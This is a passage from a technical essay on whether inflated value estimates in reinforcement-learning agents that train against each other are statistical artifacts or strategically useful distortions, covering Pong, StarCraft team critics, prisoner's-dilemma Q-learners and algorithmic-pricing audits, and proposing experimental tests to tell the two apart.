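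If a visible bias raises a player's payoff, pretending to have one should raise it even more, since the pretender gets the same favourable response and can still choose the best action. But if displaying a bias doesn't reduce the player's payoff, rivals learn to ignore the display and the advantage disappears. Heifetz and colleagues therefore consider a version in which pretending reduces a player's payoff in proportion to the square of the gap between the displayed bias and the real one. If a gap of 1 reduces the payoff by 1, then with a = 10 and b = 1 players end up with a real bias of 1.63 and display one of 2.04. The real bias is smaller than it would be under full visibility. As an example of a display that people can't fake without some disadvantage, Heifetz and colleagues cite the economist Robert Frank's suggestion that blushing after a lie is part of an automatic reaction. Someone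 who could suppress it might also react more slowly to danger.

Players who meet repeatedly may not need to see each other's beliefs. Suppose the optimist with k = 2.5 meets a realist who knows nothing about him and starts by producing 3.33. He produces 4.58, and when she sees this she cuts her output to 2.71. He then raises his to 4.90, she cuts hers to 2.55, and they soon approach 5 and 2.5. He earns 9.55 before she adjusts and 12.41 after her first cut. She only has to respond to his output, and she could do so while believing he is perfectly rational and has some other reason for producing so much. Heifetz and colleagues use this argument to defend their assumption of full visibility, provided players adjust to each other faster than biases spread through the population.

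Repeated meetings make the second condition much easier to meet, but the same rival still has to stay long enough to learn, or recognise the player from earlier meetings. An optimist who faces a new, uninformed realist in every round earns 9.55 each time and would do better with accurate beliefs.

### Evidence from people

Heller and Winter acknowledge that direct evidence of persistent strategic biases is very hard to get in real settings, because researchers can't see people's private beliefs. They point to studies of "depressive realism", in which healthy and clinically depressed people estimated how likely good and bad events were to happen to them. The depressed participants were more accurate than the healthy ones when both groups answered in public. Heller and Winter suggest that healthy people's beliefs have a strategic component, which depression weakens. But the difference could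 also arise because people give flattering answers in public without believing them.

Heller and Winter's theory also predicts that cooperation is easier to sustain when players raise their own actions in response to others raising theirs than when they lower them. Potters and Suetens (2009) found this pattern in laboratory games, but cooperation alone does not show that the players held false beliefs, or that they held them because of how others responded.

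## Value errors in agents trained against each other

Researchers can inspect a trained agent's value estimates directly, which they can't do with people's beliefs. If a critic can develop a strategic distortion, it should happen when several agents learn together, because each agent's estimates shape its behaviour and the others learn from that behaviour. But learning together also makes each agent's rewards harder to predict, which produces ordinary overestimation.

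### Two players who both expect to win

In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) trained two DQN agents to play *Pong* against each other. Each agent saw only the screen and learned independently. In the fully competitive version, the agent that scored a point received +1 and the other received −1. After 12.5 million steps of training, both played reasonably well, but in most game situations both predicted a return near 0.5, when two equally skilled players should expect about zero.

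The two agents' predictions of 0.5 can't both be right about the same match. Every reward to one agent is an equal loss to the other, so their discounted returns always add up to zero. If the left player's true value in some position is *v*, the right player's is −*v*. Their errors are then 0.5 − *v* and 0.5 + *v*, so the agents overestimate by 0.5 on average, even when one of them is winning.

Tampuu and colleagues attribute this to Q-learning's known bias and suggest Double Q-learning as a possible remedy, but they did not test it. The bias probably contributed, but there may be another cause. Q-learning computes its targets as if the agent will play greedily from now on, while the agent's data come from an opponent that still makes 5% of its moves at random. Suppose a greedy player wins 60% of points against such an opponent, so each point is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to that player on average,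 ignoring discounting. Both agents could then correctly learn a value of 0.2, each for a match in which only the other makes random moves. Both values would be too high for a match between them on equal terms, and Double Q-learning would not correct that.

The estimates still tracked the state of play, falling when the ball was coming towards the agent and rising when it was heading for the opponent. Nothing suggests that the inflated level helped either agent. Neither network had access to the other's estimates, and false beliefs bring no strategic gain in a zero-sum game against opponents who are free to hold accurate ones.

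In other versions of the game, Tampuu and colleagues lowered the reward for scoring step by step from +1 to −1. At −1, both agents lost a point whenever the ball went out. Rallies averaged about 6 hits with a reward of −0.5, 410 with −0.75 and 655 with −1. The researchers suggest that agents with more accurate estimates might have started cooperating at a higher reward. If so, overestimation kept the agents competing at some rewards where cooperation would have been better for both.

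### Other learners as a source of noise

The value of an action in *Pong* depends on what the opponent does next, and the opponent keeps changing as it learns. Tampuu and colleagues call this an "ever-moving target".

To see how this enlarges maximization bias, suppose a rival switches unpredictably between two styles of play. Each of the agent's two actions earns +1 against one style and −1 against the other, so both are worth 0 on average. The agent uses a large step size, so each estimate mostly reflects the last time it tried that action. If it tried the two actions at unrelated times, the estimates' errors are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. As in the earlier two-action example, the higher estimate averages 0.5. The rival needn't know anything about the agent's estimates, and a change in the weather that affected rewards in the same way would produce the same bias.

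More experience helps an agent less against a learning rival than it does with random rewards. The agent can average out the noise in a slot machine's payouts, but its older experience with the rival reflects a strategy the rival no longer uses. Giving more weight to recent rounds keeps the value estimates up to date but makes them noisier.

Out-of-date estimates can also be wrong in a consistent direction, even when the algorithm takes no maximum over actions. Results from earlier games overstate an agent's prospects if its opponent is improving and understate them if its teammate is. When estimates exceed returns in a competitive game, part of the gap may therefore come from outdated data rather than maximization bias.

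### Teams with one shared critic

Most recent work on overestimation with several agents concerns teams that share a reward. During training, a central critic estimates the value of each joint action, which consists of one action per agent. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QSIM*, give an upper bound on the resulting bias. If N agents have *m* actions each, and the estimate for every joint action has a normal error with standard deviation σ, then

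maximization bias ≤ σ √( 2N ln *m* )

With ten actions per agent, the upper bound on the bias is 2.15σ for one agent, 4.80σ for five and 6.79σ for ten. The actual bias may be much lower. For one agent with ten equally good actions, it is 1.54σ.

How fast the bias grows with the number of agents, N, depends on what is held fixed. In the simplest team methods, the joint value is the sum of one number per agent, so the highest joint value is the sum of each agent's highest number. Suppose each agent has ten equally good actions, and the numbers for those actions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then adds 1.54 to the bias and five agents add 7.7, so the bias is proportional to N. The formula has a square root because it holds the error in the joint estimate fixed, whereas in this example that error grows as √N. *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet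 Regularizer* (2025) similarly traces the problem to each agent's maximum over its own noisy estimates, citing a proof by Gan and co-authors. It adds that errors can accumulate while the network is being optimised, which earlier work had overlooked.

Li and colleagues measured the value error of QMIX, a widely used team method, throughout training in simulated *StarCraft* battles. QMIX developed a substantial positive error, while their own method, QSIM, had a smaller one on the same maps.

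QSIM replaces the value of the best-looking joint action with a weighted average. The average covers joint actions in which at most one agent departs from its greedy choice, which means evaluating 50 candidates for five agents with ten actions each. Actions whose predicted effects resemble those of the greedy choice get more weight. An average can't exceed the highest value in it, so the target is never above the usual one. (The paper's proof requires the weights to add up to 1, but its printed formula makes them add up to 1 for each agent, so a division by N seems to be missing.)

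The researchers report these median win rates at the end of training, from five runs per map:

| Map | QMIX | QMIX with QSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 2s3z (easy) | 97.9% | 99.4% |
| 8m vs 9m (hard) | 69.4% | 96.6% |
| MMM2 (very hard) | 38.3% | 75.6% |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z (very hard) | 15.0% | 57.1% |

The gains are large, but averaging also makes the targets steadier, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from reducing bias. RIIT, a well-tuned competing method that keeps QMIX's basic design, did better on the last map, with a win rate of 65.6%. RES, an earlier method that also averages over nearby joint actions to reduce overestimation, had a win rate of 72.4% on MMM2 but only 0.4% on the last map.

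*B3C* (2025) uses a blunter correction for teams that learn from stored data without playing new games. It caps the critic's target at the highest return in the data, or at a multiple of it. If the best stored episode earned 20 and the cap is set there, a target of 27 becomes 20. The cap stops estimates from growing without limit, but it leaves an estimate of 15 unchanged even if the action is worth only 8.

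In these team results, one critic serves several actors that share the same reward. No separate party could respond in a way that benefits the critic's holder, whether at an accurate player's expense or simply by pursuing its own interest, so the results are evidence about training artifacts.

### Compte's biased Q-learners

A bias can help when the learners have separate interests. In *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, Compte (2023) simulated two Q-learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each learner chooses to cooperate or defect. Each earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 2.5 and the cooperator loses 0.5.

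The agents have no memory of earlier rounds except through two value estimates, Q(C) for cooperating and Q(D) for defecting. After an action that earns *r*, the agent updates that action's estimate:

Q(action) ← (1 − α) Q(action) + α [ (1 − γ) r + γ max Q ]

The factor (1 − γ) keeps the estimates on the same scale as the payoff from one round. In the main simulations, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, and each agent picks an action at random in 10% of rounds.

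An ordinary Q-learner cooperates when Q(C) is higher than Q(D). Compte's agents instead cooperate when

Q(C) + b > Q(D)

where *b* is a fixed bias. He tried values of *b* from 0 to 0.08 for each player, running every combination 90 times for 10,000 rounds. The agents started with Q(C) = 0.95 and Q(D) = 1, which favours defection.

| Player 1's bias | Player 2's bias | Rounds in which both cooperate | Player 1's average payoff | Player 2's average payoff |
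|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16% | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 50% | 1.45 | 1.56 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 74% | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 81% | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 19% | 0.50 | 1.89 |

The rise from 16% to 50% requires only one biased player. That player's payoff increases by 0.29, so it has a reason to adopt the bias on its own, although its unbiased partner gains even more. Too large a bias hurts the biased player, because its partner learns to defect against a player who keeps cooperating.

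Unbiased agents do badly because they get stuck defecting. While both are defecting, an agent that tries cooperating on its own loses 0.5, which confirms that defecting is better. To learn otherwise, both must try cooperating at once, which happens in about one round in 400. Suppose Q(D) is 1 and failed experiments have left Q(C) at 0.925 for both. When they do cooperate by chance, the target is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.05, and Q(C) rises halfway to it, to 0.9875. This is still below 1, so unbiased agents go back to defecting. If each agent has a bias that adds 0.04 to Q(C), they compare 1.0275 with 1 and cooperate again. The bias also helps prevent cooperation from breaking down, by shortening the stretches in which the two estimates are nearly equal and the players keep switching.

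Compte looks for an equilibrium, a pair of biases where neither player would gain by changing its own. If the partner has a bias of 0.04, a player's payoffs from the five available biases are 1.56, 1.71, 1.74, 1.69 and 1.49, so 0.04 is the best reply to itself. A bias of 0.06 is also a best reply to itself, but only narrowly, with a payoff of 1.81 against 1.80 for the next best bias. In runs of 100,000 rounds, the equilibria are instead at 0.02 and 0.04.

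The result also depends on the learning rate and the payoffs. When the learning rate α is 0.1, a player gains nothing by being the first to adopt a bias, so having no bias is an equilibrium, as is a shared bias of 0.06. If cooperating alone earns 0.5 instead of losing 0.5, zero bias is the only equilibrium in the long runs, because unbiased agents then escape mutual defection easily enough.

Compte found a similar effect with two firms choosing among seven prices. The bias in this case favours prices that would be profitable if the rival charged the same. Unbiased firms charged the lowest price about 60% of the time and earned roughly 2.25 each. Firms with the equilibrium bias of 0.03 earned 3.01 each, compared with 3.53 under full collusion.

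In Compte's model, a player benefits from its bias because another learner responds to the behaviour the bias causes. The bias, *b*, is in the decision rule, and the update uses Q(C) and Q(D) without it, so the stored estimates need not be distorted for the player to benefit. Compte presents *b* as a way to compensate for estimates that are already misleading, such as a low Q(C) based on lone experiments. Like the firm owner who enjoys producing, the players are committed to a way of acting without needing a false belief.

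The agents also don't develop the bias through Q-learning. Compte assumes that each player finds its best bias, and doesn't model the search. He suggests that a company might find it by testing two versions of its software and keeping the one that earns more.

A bias of 0.04 in the decision rule stays the same whatever the agent experiences, but the same amount added once to the stored estimate Q(C) would soon fade. Because α is 0.5, the next attempt at cooperation would halve the addition if Q(D) were higher than Q(C).

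### Self-play and optimistic starting values

In a second study of the prisoner's dilemma, inflated value estimates are part of how agents learn to cooperate. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2025) examines agents that remember the previous round. The agents start out always defecting, but under certain conditions they learn a policy known as Pavlov, or "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates if both players did the same thing last time and defects otherwise.

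The proof requires the starting estimates to be optimistic, but within limits. With Compte's payoffs and γ = 0.6, defecting together forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 and cooperating together forever is worth 5. The following starting estimates meet the conditions:

| Previous round | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 3 | 3.5 |
| Both cooperated | 4 | 4.5 |

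If the agents never explore, learning then goes through three stages:

1. Both agents defect, and the estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls from 3.5 towards 2.5. Once it drops below 3, cooperating looks better, so both switch to cooperating after mutual defection.
2. They now alternate between cooperating together and defecting together. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 4.5 towards 3.44, its value under this alternation. Once it drops below 4, they cooperate after mutual cooperation too.
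3. They keep cooperating, and the estimate for doing so rises from 4 towards 5.

The starting values determine the outcome. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection started at 2, the estimate for defecting would never fall below it, and the agents would defect forever. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation started at 3.2, they would get stuck alternating.

Whether these starting values are overestimates depends on the policies used to calculate the true values. Against a partner who always defects, cooperating once and then defecting is worth −0.5 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 1, so the initial estimates of 3 and 4 are far too high. Under the policy the agents eventually learn, both true values are 5, so the same estimates are too low. Bertrand and colleagues quote a definition of optimistic values as larger than the optimal ones, but their conditions keep the initial estimate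 for continued cooperation below the 5 it eventually reaches.

The optimistic agents abandon defection because it earns less than they expected, just as an optimistic agent playing alone would abandon a bad slot machine. Neither agent responds to the other's error, because both use the same table of estimates and so change their behaviour in the same round. If only one of them switched to cooperation, it would lose 0.5 and learn not to do it again. The agents benefit from having the same error, as do two firms that share a bias and both restrict their output.

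The researchers prove that the agents still reach a cooperative policy with high probability when they explore, if the exploration rate and step size are small enough. In their simulations, cooperation disappeared at an exploration rate of 0.2.

They also tested neural networks, whose starting estimates are hard to set by hand. They first trained each network for 500 iterations against a partner that acted at random, and then against itself. The agents began by always defecting and reached Pavlov after about 6,000 iterations. Training against the random partner left the networks with an estimate of defection's value that was too high for self-play. With the payoffs above, defecting against that partner earns 1.75 per round on average and so has a value of 4.375, well above the 2.5 that mutual defection is worth.

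Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that the shared table is the main limitation of their proof. They cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) in which separate learners switched between strategies but played Pavlov most of the time. This suggests that the cooperation also occurs outside self-play, though perhaps for a different reason.

### Why a critic tends to lose a useful error

None of these studies shows a critic developing a strategic distortion unprompted. Such a distortion would be hard to sustain, partly because each update moves the critic's estimate towards its target and does not reward the estimate for its effect on other agents. Heifetz and Spiegel's optimist keeps his belief by dismissing bad results, but a Q-learning firm in his place would lower its estimate towards what it actually earned.

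A useful value error can also disappear because another agent's response makes the estimate accurate. If an agent overestimates the return to cooperation and its partner responds by cooperating more, the actual return rises towards the estimate. The agent still benefits once the error is gone.

A strategic error would therefore need a source that ordinary updates don't correct. Maximization bias is one, since it can last as long as the value estimates stay noisy. A company could train pricing agents with different numbers of critics, let them compete against rivals that learn, and keep the version that earns the most. If that version earned more because its inflated estimates changed how rivals set their prices, the company's selection would preserve a strategic error in the critic. Compte's simulations make this plausible for a bias in the decision rule, but they don't test it for a bias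 in the value estimates.

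## How to tell a training artifact from a strategic distortion

When an agent that trains alongside others has inflated value estimates, the error may be a training artifact or a strategic distortion. It can also be both, if the learning procedure produces the error and selection then keeps it because it gives the agent a strategic advantage.

### The argument that overestimation is not strategic

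The case for treating ordinary overestimation as a training artifact has three premises:

1. Overestimation arises when no other agent is present.
2. Training moves a critic's estimates towards their targets and gives the critic no reward for how others respond to them.
3. Changing the estimator changes the error roughly as the statistics predict.

If all three are true, then noisy estimates, taking the maximum and bootstrapping are enough to explain the error without other agents' responses.

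The roulette and Atari experiments support the first premise, but they show only what can happen without other agents. In multi-agent training, opponents help determine the data a critic learns from, and some exploit this. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), a method in which an agent accounts for how its own behaviour will change what its opponent learns.

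Suppose a rival cooperates while an agent is learning, then defects once the agent has come to rely on it. The agent's critic will overrate cooperation, an error it would not have made if it had trained alone. A strategic distortion must raise its holder's payoff, but this error benefits the rival. It is therefore still a training artifact, even though it came from manipulated data rather than from taking a maximum over noisy estimates.

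The second premise is true of an ordinary update, but developers often add a stage that does depend on payoffs. They may train several versions of an agent and keep the one that earns the most reward, or automate the process with population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best-performing 20%. The copies include the learners' parameters as well as settings such as the learning rate, so this kind of selection could preserve a particular error in a critic. A designer who chooses the number of critics, by contrast, can preserve only a procedure that tends to produce such errors.

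Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that population-based training can produce behaviour that the learning rule does not reward. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. Because the agent's discount factor is zero, its updates depend only on the current round's reward, so it should learn to defect. Agents trained without population-based training nearly always did, but with it, agents in large populations often learned to cooperate.

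The experiment shows that we can't work out what a training process favours from the update rule alone. It does not show that selection preserves value errors, because these agents had no critic and each competed only against its past self.

Krueger and colleagues also ran Q-learning on the same task five times without any selection, and in three of the runs the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly sees the reward for cooperating after cooperating, which is 0, and the reward for defecting after defecting, which is −0.5. Its value estimates for the two moves can therefore stay close together, even though defecting earns more after either move. The cooperation came from this statistical error in the value estimates, although the agent seemed to be planning ahead.

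The evidence for the third premise is strong. Training two value functions reduced overestimation in most Atari games, and agents with clipped targets underestimated values on simulated robots. But these results concern where the error comes from, and an error that began as an artifact may persist because it gives a strategic advantage. In the pricing example at the end of the previous section, a different estimator would reduce the error as the statistics predict, even though the company had kept it for its effect on rivals. Such an error has a mixed origin because it persists through selection after the estimator produces it.

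The argument therefore works for an agent whose developers fix the estimator in advance and never select for payoffs earned against responsive opponents. For other agents, it shows where the error came from, but not whether the error would have persisted if nobody had responded to it.

### Six tests

The table shows what each explanation predicts. The last column assumes that selection on payoffs continues, because a strategic distortion would not disappear as soon as it stopped being beneficial.

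| Test | Training artifact | Strategic distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the other agents | The error remains if rewards are as noisy as before | The error no longer pays, and selection removes it |
| Vary the noise and the number of actions | The error grows with noise and with the number of nearly equal actions | The error depends on how strongly others respond, and may shrink if noise hides it from them |
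| Use a double or clipped estimator | The error falls or becomes negative | The agent loses the benefit of others' responses, and selection favours anything that restores the error |
| Stop opponents from responding | The error stays about the same if opponents are as changeable as before | The error no longer pays, and selection removes it |
| Compare corrected and uncorrected agents | Any advantage of the uncorrected agent remains when opponents can't respond | The uncorrected agent earns more, but only when opponents can respond |
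| Change the game so that the opposite error would pay | The error keeps its sign | The error changes sign |

An error that is part training artifact and part strategic distortion shows signs of both. It grows with noise and shrinks with a double estimator, as an artifact does, but it raises the agent's payoff only when others respond, as a strategic distortion does. An experimenter who only tried a new estimator would call it an artifact, while one who only compared payoffs might miss that it came from maximizing over noisy estimates.

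### An audit of pricing agents

Researchers have used similar tests to challenge a strategic interpretation of pricing agents' behavior. In 2020, Calvano and co-authors reported that pairs of Q-learning agents in a simulated market learned to charge high prices. When they forced one agent to cut its price for one period, the other agent cut its price too, and then both prices recovered. Calvano and co-authors interpreted the second agent's cut as a punishment that kept prices high by making price cuts unprofitable.

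Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of agents and reproduced the pattern. Both prices recovered in 98% of pairs, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 92%. They then ran two more tests with learning still switched off. When they forced an agent to raise its price instead, its partner still cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. They also matched the agents with a scripted rival that charged a high price until it was undercut and a low price forever afterward. Within four periods, 77% of the agents had undercut it.

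When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from different training runs, a price index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price fell from 0.67 to 0.13. They also wrote punishing policies by hand in the same format as the agents' tables, which showed that the agents could have stored such a policy but had not learned one.

One of their results bears on errors in the value estimates, though they did not measure those errors. For each agent, they calculated the most profitable way to play against its partner's fixed policy. This would have earned 17.5% more on average than the agent did, or 10.4% more in five pairs that trained until their policies were stable. The agents miss this gain because they explore less and less as training goes on, so many of their estimates stay near their starting values or reflect only a few tries.

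Untested estimates like these persist because the agents have stopped trying the alternatives. They could look strategic, since they help keep prices high and both agents profit, but an agent with accurate estimates would earn more against the same partner, at least until the partner adjusted.

### What else changes in each test

Removing the other agents removes their responses, the noise they add and, for a critic that values joint actions, most of the actions it evaluates. The bound from Li and colleagues suggests that the error may then be smaller even if no other agent ever responded to it. A fairer comparison replaces the other agents with a random process that makes rewards vary as much as before.

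Economists use a similar substitution with people. In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban consider why people contribute to a shared fund when they would earn more by keeping their money. Contributors may be confused about the game, or they may have social motives such as altruism. In some experiments, part of the group plays with automata that follow a predetermined plan. Nobody has a social reason to be generous to an automaton, so contributions in those games are a sign of confusion.

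Changing the estimator also changes how the agent explores, because the agent uses its estimates to choose actions. For example, the two agents that Nagarajan and colleagues compared collected different data because only one acted on an average of two value functions. An experimenter could avoid this by letting one agent choose all the actions while several extra critics, each with a different estimator, learn from its experience.

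The extra critics would have their own problem. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) examined it in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using pairs of Double DQN agents. Both agents in a pair learned from the same batches of experience in the same order, but only the active one chose the actions that produced the data. They modelled the design on a 1963 experiment in which two young animals received the same visual input but only one controlled their movements.

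The passive agents usually played much worse than the active ones. In about 12 of 57 Atari games, they also strongly overestimated some action values, and the errors grew as training went on. A passive agent can't correct an overestimate by trying the overrated action. The extra critics in the proposed experiment would all be passive, so the differences between their errors would be more informative than the size of any one error.

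Whether corrected or uncorrected agents earn more depends on how common each kind is. He and Libgober describe cases of "stability reversal", in which agents hold one of two competing theories and whichever group is in the majority earns more. This can happen because agents form their beliefs from the matches they play, and matches among agents with the same theory may lead them to more profitable beliefs. A single uncorrected agent among many corrected ones might therefore do badly even if its error would raise its payoff once the error was common. The experimenter should compare payoffs at several population shares, such as 10%, 50% and 90%.

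The sign of the error helps distinguish an artifact from a strategic distortion only if a change in the game would reverse the strategic prediction. A plain maximum tends to push estimates up and clipping tends to push them down, so a single positive or negative error is consistent with either explanation. The market game from the section on false beliefs allows such a change. With a = 10 and b = 1, selection favours firms that overestimate a by 2. Suppose each firm also receives 5 for every unit its rival produces. This payment doesn't depend on the firm's own output, so the firm's best reply stays the same. But each firm now gains if its rival produces more, and the rival produces more when the firm produces less. The general formula of Heifetz and Spiegel then gives a stable bias of −1 instead of +2, while a plain maximum would still push estimates up. The payment also makes rewards noisier,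 which could make an artifact larger but would not reverse its sign.

### Replaying an opponent

The easiest way to stop an opponent from responding is to freeze its policy, but this also removes the noise caused by changes in that policy, so maximization bias should fall. An experimenter who saw the error shrink might then wrongly conclude that it had depended on the opponent's responses.

A better control would replay the opponent's policies from another run. This is a proposed design, not an established method:

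1. Train an opponent against a learning agent in the usual way, and save the opponent's policy at regular intervals.
2. Train a new agent in the same game. At each stage of its training, use the opponent's policy from the same stage of the earlier run.
3. Compare the new agent's value error and payoff with those of agents whose opponents learn from them.

The replayed opponent changes as much as a live one, but the new agent can't influence how it changes. If the opponent's changes only add noise, the agent's value error should be about the same against either opponent.

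The design replays policies instead of recorded experience so that the new agent still chooses its own actions. An agent that learned only from recorded experience, like Ostrovski and colleagues' passive agents, might overestimate values for that reason alone. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) reuses the passive-agent design, training a "tandem agent" on another agent's batches in their original order.

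A replayed policy may still react to the agent's last move, as tit-for-tat does, so an error could still benefit the agent by changing what the opponent does within a game. In a game where players move simultaneously, the experimenter could replay the opponent's recorded actions instead. This would make less sense in *Pong*, where the opponent's paddle would follow a ball from an earlier match.

The recordings may also contain concessions to the earlier agent. If that agent overestimated its returns and its rival learned to back down, the recorded rival will back down whatever the new agent does. A high return against a recording is therefore not evidence that the new agent's own error raises its return. To test this, the experimenter has to run corrected and uncorrected agents against the same recordings and compare their returns.

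Context swapping, which Krueger and colleagues propose for a different purpose, could let the opponents keep reacting. It rotates learners through separate copies of an environment, so each learner's effects on its environment fall on the next learner to arrive. In most cases in their prisoner's dilemma experiment, it brought cooperation back down to near the level without selection. Rotating pricing agents among rivals in the same way would pass the benefit of one agent's error to another agent, so selection would be less likely to preserve the error. However, the method did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender.

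### An invented example

Suppose a company uses a Q-learning agent to choose among eight levels of output in a market with one rival that is also learning. The numbers here are invented. The company trained many versions of the agent and kept the one that earned most. Rescaled to the payoff from one round, the agent's value estimate is 12.0, but it earns 10.5, so its error is +1.5. The errors are largest for high outputs, whose payoffs vary most, so the agent produces more than it would with accurate estimates.

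The company first looks for the source of the error. It replaces the rival with random changes in demand that make payoffs equally variable, and the error is +1.4. Halving the noise reduces it to +0.7. With two output levels instead of eight, the error is +0.6, close to the 0.64 that Thrun and Schwartz's formula would give if all the actions were equally good. With a double estimator, it is only +0.1. These results suggest maximization bias.

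Next, the company trains corrected agents, which use the double estimator, and uncorrected ones against three kinds of rival:

| Rival | Error of the uncorrected agent | Payoff of the uncorrected agent | Payoff of the corrected agent | Payoff difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from the agent | +1.5 | 10.5 | 9.9 | +0.6 |
| Replayed from other runs | +1.4 | 9.5 | 9.8 | −0.3 |
| Frozen | +0.6 | 9.7 | 9.8 | −0.1 |

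Against a live rival, the uncorrected agent earns 0.6 more than the corrected one. Against replayed rivals it earns 0.3 less, because it still produces too much and the rival no longer cuts output in response. The rival's response is therefore worth about 0.9 to the uncorrected agent. The error falls to +0.6 against the frozen rival, but most of that fall comes from the loss of noise, since the error is still +1.4 against replayed rivals, which don't respond either. Testing against the frozen rival alone could have wrongly suggested that the error depended on the rival's response.

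The company still doesn't know whether the error survived because it increases the agents' payoffs. To find out, it repeats the original selection with versions whose corrections range from none to strong, then measures the winners' errors in fresh runs. The winners overestimate by an average of 1.5 when rivals learn from the agents, compared with 0.1 when rivals are recordings. If the company adds a payment for each unit the rival produces, as in the sign test, the winners underestimate by 0.8, while ordinary Q-learning without selection still overestimates.

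The error in the company's agent therefore has a mixed origin. Maximization bias produces it, and selection keeps it because of how rivals respond. If the uncorrected agent had also earned 0.3 less than the corrected one against live rivals, the same +1.5 error would have been an ordinary artifact that lowered the company's profits.

### Bluffing with an accurate estimate

A bluff can also bring its player a benefit by misleading others, but it requires no error in the player's own estimates. Suppose a poker agent has a hand that will lose if its opponent calls. The pot contains 100, and the agent can bet 50. If the opponent folds half the time, the bet is worth

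0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25

If betting is worth 25 and giving up the hand is worth 0, the agent should bet. A critic that values the bet at 25 is accurate, even though the bet may lead the opponent to wrongly think that the agent has a strong hand.

An agent can publish an inflated forecast while its critic stores an accurate one. To tell this bluff from a value error, an experimenter has to read the critic's estimate directly and compare it with the returns. Compte's biased learners need the same check, because only their decision rule is biased.

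The comparison can go wrong if the opponent has recently changed. Suppose the opponent learns to call 80% of the time. The bet is now worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 = −20, so a critic that still values it at 25 overestimates it by 45. This error is a training artifact caused by outdated data, and more experience against the new opponent should correct it.

Correcting the critic doesn't stop a bluff, but it removes the advantage of a strategic distortion. An agent with a perfectly accurate critic will keep bluffing when the opponent folds half the time, because the bet is worth 25. The house seller who wrongly believes she has another buyer will accept 80 once she learns the truth, and a buyer who knows this will no longer offer 100.
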